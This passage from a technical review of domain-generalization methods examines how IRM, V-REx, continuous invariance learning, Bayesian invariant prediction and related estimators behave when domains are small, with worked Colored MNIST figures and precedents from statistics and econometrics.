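which falls without limit as c grows. With 50 samples per domain and λ = 100, it is lower than the objective for a perfect fit to the training labels once c exceeds 0.49. IRMv1 has the same problem with the logarithmic loss when λ is above about 1.8. The network can make one answer in a domain confidently wrong and keep the others moderately confident and right. The plug-in penalties can't cause this, because they are never negative.

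This may have harmed IRM on the WILDS wildlife photos, where the correction subtracts an amount equal to the likely shortfall in the penalty estimate.

Setting negative values to zero only partly solves the problem. With 49 images per domain, a network that relies on colour could still cancel its penalty of 0.0025 by raising the measured variance of its losses by about 0.12. It would have to do this without increasing the differences between domains, which means balancing its errors on particular training images. A linear layer on fixed features has little capacity for that, but a large network may have enough.

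The correction is safer for comparing finished models on samples not used in training. With 10,000 held-out images in 1,024 domains, the standard error for the shape model is about 0.0009, roughly a third of the colour signal. A researcher could use such an estimate to choose λ without using the test domain. With hundreds of candidates, however, the lowest estimate will be lowest partly by chance.

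### Noise in the gradients

The correction changes how much each sample counts during training. In the V-REx gradient derived in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, all samples from a domain share a weight that depends on the domain's empirical risk. That risk includes each sample's own loss, so a chance error on a sample affects both its gradient and its weight. Under the all-pairs penalty, the weight of sample i is proportional to

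1 + 2λ(average loss of the other samples in the domain − R̄).

For a fixed model, this weight is independent of the sample's own gradient, apart from the tiny effect of estimating R̄, so the penalty's gradient is correct on average. But the weights are about as noisy as under the plug-in penalty, and many are still negative.

With small batches, the program has to sample images in pairs from the same domain. For a batch of 512, it can draw two images from each of 256 domains. The shape model's corrected penalty then has a standard deviation of 0.012 in a single batch, almost five times the colour signal. Averaging over batches reduces this noise towards the standard error for the full dataset, but it doesn't remove the plug-in penalty's bias of 0.094 on the same batches.

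### Data that the correction cannot handle

The samples in each pair have to be independent. If the losses of two samples in a domain have correlation ρ for reasons unrelated to the domain's true risk, the corrected penalty is biased by ρσ², whatever the domain size. For the shape model, a correlation of 0.01 adds 0.0019 to the penalty, three quarters of the colour signal. With wildlife photos, a program could reduce this bias by pairing only photos taken on different days.

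A domain with one sample has no pairs, so it contributes nothing to the corrected penalty. If every domain is like this, we cannot separate σ² from τ² without a further assumption, for example that risks are similar at neighbouring times. If domain sizes vary, the correction works for domains with at least two samples, but it would not detect a spurious feature that fails only in the single-sample domains.

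Nor does the correction remove real differences in difficulty, such as those between hospitals with different shares of smokers.

### The same correction in statistics

Statisticians have long separated differences between groups from variation within them. In the classical analysis of variance components, the between-group mean square has expected value σ² + mτ², and the within-group mean square has expected value σ². Subtracting the within-group mean square from the between-group one and dividing by m gives the first correction above. Lum and colleagues' fairness estimator takes the same approach.

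Random-effects meta-analysis applies the same idea to medical studies. Each study has its own true effect and sampling error, and the analyst wants to estimate the variance of the true effects. The widely used method that Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird published in 1986 takes the observed variation between the studies' results, subtracts the part expected from sampling error, and sets a negative result to zero.

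Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described a related failure in 1948. Suppose a dataset consists of many pairs of measurements, where each pair has its own unknown mean but all the measurements have the same variance. The maximum-likelihood estimate of that variance converges to half the true value as the number of pairs grows, because each new pair adds another mean to estimate. Each new small domain likewise adds another unknown risk to estimate, so adding more of them doesn't remove the bias of the plug-in penalty.

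The all-pairs penalty is also close to jackknife instrumental variables, a method from economics that Joshua Angrist, Guido Imbens and Alan Krueger described in 1999. In one common application, researchers estimate the effect of a prison sentence by using the differences in strictness between judges. If each judge has few cases, a judge's measured strictness depends partly on the case under study, which biases the result. The jackknife measures strictness only from the judge's other cases. The all-pairs penalty similarly multiplies each centred loss by the average of the others in its domain.

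A recent example is *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), which estimates how much a language model's expected score varies between questions when the model answers each question only a few times. Questions correspond to domains and repeated answers to samples. In a comparison of two models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the uncorrected estimate had a relative error of 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions, and the correction reduced the error to an acceptable level. The correction mattered this much because the real differences between questions were much smaller than the variation between repeated answers, just as τ² is often much smaller than σ². The paper also recommends sampling without replacement when multiplying two answers from the same model, for the same reason that the two IRM batches must not overlap.

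Corrections can be unstable when there is too little data. *V-statistics and Variance Estimation* (2019) studies predictions that average many separately trained models. Existing estimates of their variance were severely biased when there were too few models. A corrected estimate was fairly accurate with 100 models, but the paper warns that the correction may cause instability with very few.

These precedents support using the correction to measure a fixed quantity. They provide much less evidence about using it in training, where the network's losses change in response to the estimate.

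### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to compare corrected and plug-in invariance penalties as domains get smaller. Ahuja and colleagues use a corrected penalty in their theory, but their experiments compare IRM only with ERM.

A researcher could test the correction with the splitting experiment of Lin and colleagues, training V-REx on Colored MNIST with 2 to 1,024 domains. One set of runs would use the plug-in penalty, and the other would use the corrected penalty with negative averages set to zero. Both sets should use the same batches and the same search over λ. If sampling bias causes the decline, the corrected penalty should keep test accuracy near its two-domain level. Repeating the runs with a linear layer on fixed features would show whether any remaining decline comes from the network fitting its training samples.

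## Sharing information between domains

If every domain has a single sample and the domain labels have no order or structure, the labels carry no information about invariance. For example, in one population of domains, colour might agree with the class label 90% of the time in half of the domains and 80% in the other half. In another population, it might agree 85% of the time in every domain, which would make colour as stable as shape. One image from a randomly chosen domain has an 85% chance of agreement in both populations, so both produce datasets with exactly the same distribution, and no method can tell the populations apart, however many domains a researcher collects.

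A second image per domain would distinguish the two populations. Colour agrees with the label in both images 72.5% of the time in the first population and 72.25% in the second, and the difference of 0.0025 is τ². With only one image per domain, some other information has to relate the domains, such as their order in time, a description of each one, or a mechanism they share. Giving each sample a different arbitrary domain name doesn't provide this information, and Lin and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that learning invariance is generally impossible without information about the domains.

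### Merging domains

The simplest way to share information is to merge small domains into larger ones. This lowers the noise but averages away any real differences between the merged domains. Suppose a researcher merges the 1,024 domains of the split Colored MNIST data into 16 groups of 64, so each group has 3,125 images. The table gives the expected V-REx penalties, with the error rate as the loss. The figures follow from the noise formula and are not published results.

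| Grouping | Colour's τ² | Shape penalty | Colour penalty | λ needed to select shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No merging | 0.0025 | 0.0038 | 0.0051 | 82 |
| Like with like | 0.0025 | 0.00006 | 0.00254 | 40 |
| At random | 0.00004 | 0.00006 | 0.00008 | about 5,200 |
| Half of each type in every group | 0 | 0.00006 | 0.00004 | none |

Merging similar domains restores the easy two-domain problem. Random merging does not help, because it divides both the signal and the noise by 64. If a penalty already favours the wrong feature, random merging cannot reverse that. In the last row, colour looks perfectly stable and also has the lower average loss.

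Domains close together in time are often alike, so merging by time is a natural choice, but each group must cover a short period compared with the time over which the domains change. If colour agreement follows a sine wave, groups that each cover a quarter of a cycle keep 81% of its variance, while groups that each cover a full cycle keep none. Lin and colleagues consider merging very hard in practice because researchers may not know beforehand how the spurious feature varies.

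*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* shows that each additional domain adds constraints, so the set of features invariant across all domains can only shrink. This excludes features that are stable in many domains but not all. The paper's method therefore shares invariances within subsets of domains. This keeps more predictive information, but a feature that is stable in one subset may fail in a new domain unlike any in that subset.

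### Inferring groups from the data

Some methods ignore the original domain labels and construct new groups. Creager and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. They train a reference model with ERM and fix it.
2. They give each training sample a probability of belonging to each of two groups, and adjust these probabilities to make the reference model's IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
3. They train a new model with an invariance method on the two groups.

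They prove that if the reference model uses only the spurious feature, the most informative split separates the samples where that feature agrees with the label from those where it disagrees. On Colored MNIST, this gives groups of about 42,500 and 7,500 images. Colour matches the label for every image in the first group and none in the second, so its τ² is 0.25, a hundred times the value for the original domains. Shape is still 75% accurate in both groups. The split would work equally well if every image came from its own domain.

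The method avoids the impossibility result by assuming that ERM prefers the spurious feature. If the reference model relied on shape instead, the groups would separate the images where shape is right from those where it is wrong. Shape would then look unstable and colour stable, so the invariance method would discard shape instead of colour. A reference model that has memorised its training labels can't be used to form the groups either, because it makes no errors on the training data.

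Creager and colleagues also tested the method on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which landbirds usually appear on land and waterbirds on water. The method raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background by 18% relative to standard training.

They also describe a simpler version that sorts samples into bins by the reference model's output, then puts the two classes in each bin into different groups. With colour as the reference, there are two bins, red and green, and two ways to combine their classes into groups. One gives the useful split, between samples whose colour agrees with their label and samples whose colour doesn't. The other puts each class in its own group, so group membership determines the label and no feature can be invariant. Both splits score equally well on the measure of violation that the simpler version maximises, but the IRMv1 penalty distinguishes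 them. Colour is right 85% of the time within each class, so a reference model with 85% confidence has a slope of zero, and so no penalty, in both single-class groups.

Other methods learn the groups from auxiliary information such as time or location. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (Lai and Wang, 2024) describes two of them, ZIN and TIVA. ZIN learns a function ρ that turns a sample's auxiliary information into weights over a few groups. It chooses ρ to maximise the IRMv1 penalty, while the predictor is trained to minimise the average loss plus that penalty. TIVA also learns which inputs to use for prediction and which to use for grouping.

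A simple ρ could divide the split Colored MNIST data at the midpoint and recover two groups of 25,000 images. A very flexible ρ could form groups that differ only by chance, which would bring back the original problem. Lai and Wang also extend V-REx to any probability distribution over domains, including a continuous one. Their formula uses true risks, so it defines the penalty for infinitely many domains but does not make it easier to estimate.

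### Continuous invariance learning

Continuous invariance learning (CIL) reverses the usual comparison. Given the invariant features, the domain carries no further information about the label. Independence is symmetric, so the label then carries no further information about the domain. CIL checks this with a numerical domain index t, such as the time of day:

1. A network Φ extracts features from the input, and a classifier w predicts the label from them.
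2. A regressor h predicts t from the features alone.
3. A second regressor g predicts t from the features and the label.
4. The penalty is the squared error of h minus the squared error of g, which is the accuracy gained by adding the label.

The full objective is

min over w, Φ and h, max over g, of

E[ ℓ(w(Φ(x)), y) + λ · { (h(Φ(x)) − t)² − (g(Φ(x), y) − t)² } ],

where ℓ is the loss on the label. The error of g has a minus sign, so maximising over g makes its predictions as accurate as possible.

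Lin and colleagues illustrate the idea with two domains, numbered 1 and 2. A spurious feature always equals the label in domain 1 and equals it half the time in domain 2. When the feature and label agree, the average domain number is 4/3. When they disagree, the sample must come from domain 2, so the average is 2. The label therefore helps predict the domain when the feature is known. For the invariant feature, the average is 3/2 whether or not it agrees with the label.

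With flexible enough regressors, the best predictions of t are its conditional means, and the penalty becomes

E[ (E[t | Φ(x), y] − E[t | Φ(x)])² ].

Theorem 2 follows directly: the penalty is zero if and only if E[t | Φ(x), y] = E[t | Φ(x)] for every label y.

CIL has more data for each estimate than V-REx because it pools samples by class. V-REx estimates the risk in each domain from only m samples, while CIL estimates the average index in each class from samples across all domains. In Colored MNIST, each class has about 25,000 images, whether they come from two domains or 50,000.

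Noise is much smaller relative to the signal than it is with V-REx. Suppose the index runs from 0 to 1 and colour agreement changes from 90% to 80% at the midpoint. The average index is then 0.485 for images where colour agrees with the label and 0.583 where it disagrees, which gives colour a penalty of 0.00123. If h and g store an average for each combination of their inputs, sampling noise gives the shape feature an expected penalty of 0.0000033, or 0.3% of colour's. For V-REx with 1,024 domains, the noise is 1.5 times the signal.

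With the logarithmic loss, CIL would select shape over both colour and the null predictor for any λ between about 114 and 78,000, compared with 13 to 28 for V-REx with 1,024 domains. The CIL range depends on the units of the index t, because measuring t from 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies the penalty by a million.

The calculation fits CIL's high accuracy in the experiment with 1,024 domains. CIL also scored higher than the other methods on the insurance, housing and server data. On the server records, its accuracy hardly changed for λ between 1,000 and 1,000,000, but it fell from about 70% to 64% when Lin and colleagues cut the regressors' hidden layers from 64 units to 32.

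Larger regressors are also risky, because g can fit chance patterns in the training data. On Colored MNIST, if g had about 735 more free parameters than h and used them to fit noise, the penalty for an invariant feature would be as large as the penalty for colour.

The pseudocode in the CIL preprint does not match the objective, and implementations should follow the objective. The pseudocode increases the error of g instead of reducing it, and omits that error when updating the features. Code that followed it literally would train the features to predict the time index, whether or not the features are invariant.

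### What the theory of CIL leaves open

Theorem 2 concerns true expectations, which correspond to unlimited data. For n samples, Lin and colleagues give a separate bound. Let Q* be the average loss plus λ times the penalty, with the best possible g. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model's Q* is at most

(1 + η) · (lowest possible Q*) + ((1 + η)/η) · (ε₁ + ε₂ + Õ(1/n) · log(1/δ)).

Here ε₁ and ε₂ measure how far from a solution training stopped, Õ omits constant and logarithmic factors, and η is any positive number. The number of domains does not appear in the bound. But the first term exceeds the optimum by a fraction η, and reducing η makes the second term larger. With the best choice of η, the excess shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even if training finds an exact solution.

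The bound also assumes that the objective is strongly convex in w, Φ and h together, and strongly concave in g. A strongly convex function has only one minimum, but in a typical network, reversing the sign of every feature and of every weight applied to it leaves the predictions unchanged. Good solutions therefore come in pairs, which contradicts the assumption unless the best solution has no features at all. Lin and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that the objective is convex in w and h when both are linear, and that very large networks behave somewhat like convex systems. The bound therefore gives only weak support to CIL with learned features.

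A more basic problem is that CIL compares only the mean of the index, while invariance requires the index's whole distribution to be independent of the label, given the features. Suppose the index t is uniform between 0 and 1, and colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in the middle half of the range and 80% in the two outer quarters. Colour is as unstable as before, with τ² = 0.0025, but the agreement rate is now symmetric about the midpoint of the range.

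| Images | Share from the middle half | Mean of t | Variance of t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees with label | 53% | 0.5 | 0.080 |
| Colour disagrees with label | 33% | 0.5 | 0.104 |

Both means are 0.5, so adding the label does not improve the prediction of t, and colour's penalty is zero. Colour also has a lower average loss than shape, so CIL selects it at every λ, even with unlimited data. V-REx would easily detect the problem with only two groups, the middle half and the rest.

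One fix is to predict several functions of the index t. Predicting (t − 0.5)² as well as t would expose colour, because the two variances in the table differ. Adding the label would remove 1.4% of this function's variance, close to the 1.5% for t when colour agreement changes at the midpoint. A set of cosine waves of increasing frequency would detect other patterns. For time of day, a sine and cosine pair also places 23:59 next to 00:00, unlike a plain minute count.

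Using too many functions makes the noise large again. Suppose the functions are uncorrelated and scaled to the same variance, and their penalties are added up. The total signal for colour is at most 0.0196, which is τ² divided by 0.85 × 0.15. Each function adds noise of 2/n for the shape feature, so with 50,000 images the total noise equals this maximum signal at about 490 functions. With 1,023 functions, enough to distinguish all 1,024 domains, the noise is about twice the maximum signal. CIL tolerates small domains because it tests for a few smooth patterns in the index rather than every possible difference between domains.

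For the same reason, the method does not suit arbitrary user numbers. If a company numbers 1,024 users at random, users with high and low colour agreement are scattered along the index. The label would then account for only about 0.002% of the index's variance, half of what sampling noise contributes for an invariant feature. A meaningful description, such as the user's age or region, could replace the number if the spurious relation varies with it.

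### Bayesian invariance modelling

Bayesian invariant prediction (BIP), which Wu and colleagues introduced in June 2025, pools the data differently. The unknown quantity is the set of invariant features, written z. For each candidate set, BIP fits one model of the outcome to each domain separately and another to all domains together. It then computes

posterior probability of z ∝ prior probability of z × Π (pooled probability of the outcome ÷ local probability of the outcome),

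where the product runs over all samples. If the set is invariant, the pooled and local models agree and the ratios are close to 1. If it is not, the local models fit better and the product becomes small.

Suppose exactly one set is invariant, the prior does not exclude it, and the fitted models converge to the true ones. Wu and colleagues prove that its posterior probability approaches 1 as the number of domains T and the samples per domain m both grow. The remaining probability shrinks at a rate of

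R · exp(−κ m T μ),

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. The number μ measures how much the local models differ from the pooled one, on average, for the non-invariant set that is hardest to rule out. R depends on the prior and grows with the number of candidate sets, which is 2ᵖ for p features if the prior allows them all.

The results need further conditions when m or T is finite. With a fixed number of domains and ever more samples in each, BIP still finds the invariant set if those domains are enough to identify it. With a fixed m and ever more domains, the pooled model becomes accurate but the local models stay biased, because each fits the noise in its own few samples. In that case, the theorem requires the invariant set to have the smallest sum of true discrepancy and fitting bias. This holds, for instance, if the bias is always smaller than μ.

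A standard approximation gives the size of this bias. Fitting noise raises the log-likelihood of a local model with k parameters by about k/(2m) per sample, where m is the number of samples in each domain. If an invariant set needs four more parameters than a spurious one, and the spurious set has a discrepancy of 0.01, each domain needs more than about 200 samples for the discrepancy to outweigh the bias. When the two sets need the same number of parameters, the bias largely cancels, as noise does in V-REx when two models have equal loss variance.

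Colored MNIST shows how serious the bias can be. Half of the labels are 1 in every domain, so the empty set of features is invariant, as shape is, and the invariant set is not unique. With 1,024 domains and equal prior probabilities, BIP would favour shape over colour by a factor of about e⁵⁰⁰. But it would favour the empty set over shape by a similar factor, because the empty set needs one parameter per domain and shape needs two. Choosing the empty set is another form of the null predictor, and a prior that excludes the empty set would prevent it.

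With one sample per domain, a local model can give every observed label a probability of 1, whichever features it uses. The posterior then depends only on the prior and the pooled fit, so BIP favours the most predictive features, as ERM does.

A hierarchical model could reduce the bias by treating the domains' parameters as draws from a common distribution and averaging over their possible values. Wu and colleagues mention that concurrent work by Francisco Madaleno and others tests invariance with such a model. They acknowledge that BIP ignores the uncertainty in its fitted models, which can obscure the result when there are few samples.

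Their simulations comparing methods used at least 50 samples per domain. With 10 features and at least 20 domains, BIP found the exact invariant set almost every time. For larger problems, they developed an approximation, BIP-VI, that estimates a separate probability for each feature instead of checking every set. With 450 features, BIP-VI's rate of exact recovery approached 1 as the number of domains rose to 40. The other invariance methods, which first reduced the features to 10, almost never found the exact set.

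Wu and colleagues also applied BIP-VI to yeast data with 1,479 gene deletions, each measured in a single sample. They merged all the deletions into one domain and used 262 samples from unmodified yeast as the other. This discards the differences between deletions but keeps the contrast between modified and unmodified cells. Held-out data confirmed 371 of BIP-VI's predictions about the effects of deletions, compared with 67 for an older invariance method. With only two domains, several sets of genes may look invariant, so Wu and colleagues recommend reporting a probability for each gene instead of a single best set.

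### Unordered domains with a shared effect

When domains have no natural order, a shared causal effect can connect them. Schur, Pfister and colleagues study experiments that measure either a cause X or an outcome Y on each cell, but never both (*Many Experiments, Few Repetitions, Unpaired Data, and Sparse Effects*, 2026). They assume that X has the same effect β on Y in every experiment, and that the experimental conditions affect Y only through X. A researcher can then average X and Y within each experiment and regress the Y averages on the X averages to estimate β.

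With r measurements of X per experiment, the usual estimate approaches

β · Q / (Q + b/r)

as the number of experiments grows. Here Q is the variance of X between experiments, and b is its total variance. If half of the variance of X lies between experiments, the estimate approaches 50% of β with two measurements per experiment, 83% with ten and 98% with a hundred. More experiments do not reduce this bias.

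Schur and colleagues' estimator, SplitUP, divides the measurements of X into separate subsets and multiplies averages from different subsets. Averaging the result over all possible splits gives the usual formula minus each measurement's product with itself, the same correction as in the all-pairs penalty. They prove that SplitUP converges to β as the number of experiments grows, even if r stays fixed. This proof covers an estimator fitted to the data, whereas the all-pairs penalty is unbiased only for a model fixed in advance. But the proof applies to a linear model with a fixed number of variables, not to a neural network. With few experiments and many measurements in each, the correction is unnecessary, and splitting makes SplitUP slightly less accurate than the uncorrected method.

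### Domains with descriptions

*Continuous Domain Generalization* (Cai, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses descriptions of the domains, such as location, time or economic development. The method learns how the best model's parameters change with the description, instead of looking for features that work in every domain. It predicts the parameters for a new domain by starting from the training domain with the most similar description.

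The table compares it with methods that receive no descriptions. The first five rows give error rates in percent, and the last gives the mean absolute error, so lower is better in every row.

| Data | ERM | IRM | V-REx | Method of Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two crescents, scaled and rotated | 34.7 | 34.4 | 34.9 | 3.2 |
| Digits, rotated, recoloured and partly covered | 31.8 | 33.0 | 32.2 | 9.5 |
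| Satellite images | 37.1 | 48.3 | 38.6 | 35.9 |
| Scientific papers | 35.6 | 37.4 | 37.3 | 34.7 |
| School portraits | 8.6 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 4.8 |
| Traffic | 16.4 | 16.6 | 20.9 | 15.1 |

The largest gains are on the two artificial datasets, where the description contains exactly the quantities that change between domains. On the crescents, the correct boundary between the classes moves with the rotation, so no single boundary is right in every domain and there is little invariant structure for an invariance penalty to exploit. The gains over ERM on satellite images and scientific papers are only about one percentage point.

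Descriptions do not always help. Simply adding them to the inputs of an ERM model reduced its error on the crescents to 13.1% but raised it on scientific papers to 38.1%. Irrelevant information in the descriptions can also increase error. When Cai and colleagues added five random numbers to each description of the crescents, their method's error rose above 30% unless it also learned to suppress uninformative dimensions.

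Unlike invariance methods, this method needs a description of a new domain before it can make predictions there. The two artificial datasets had 50 training domains each, far fewer than the thousands of small domains in the WILDS molecule or Python data. The method also learns from a separate set of model parameters for each training domain, and those parameters could also be noisy if the domains are very small.
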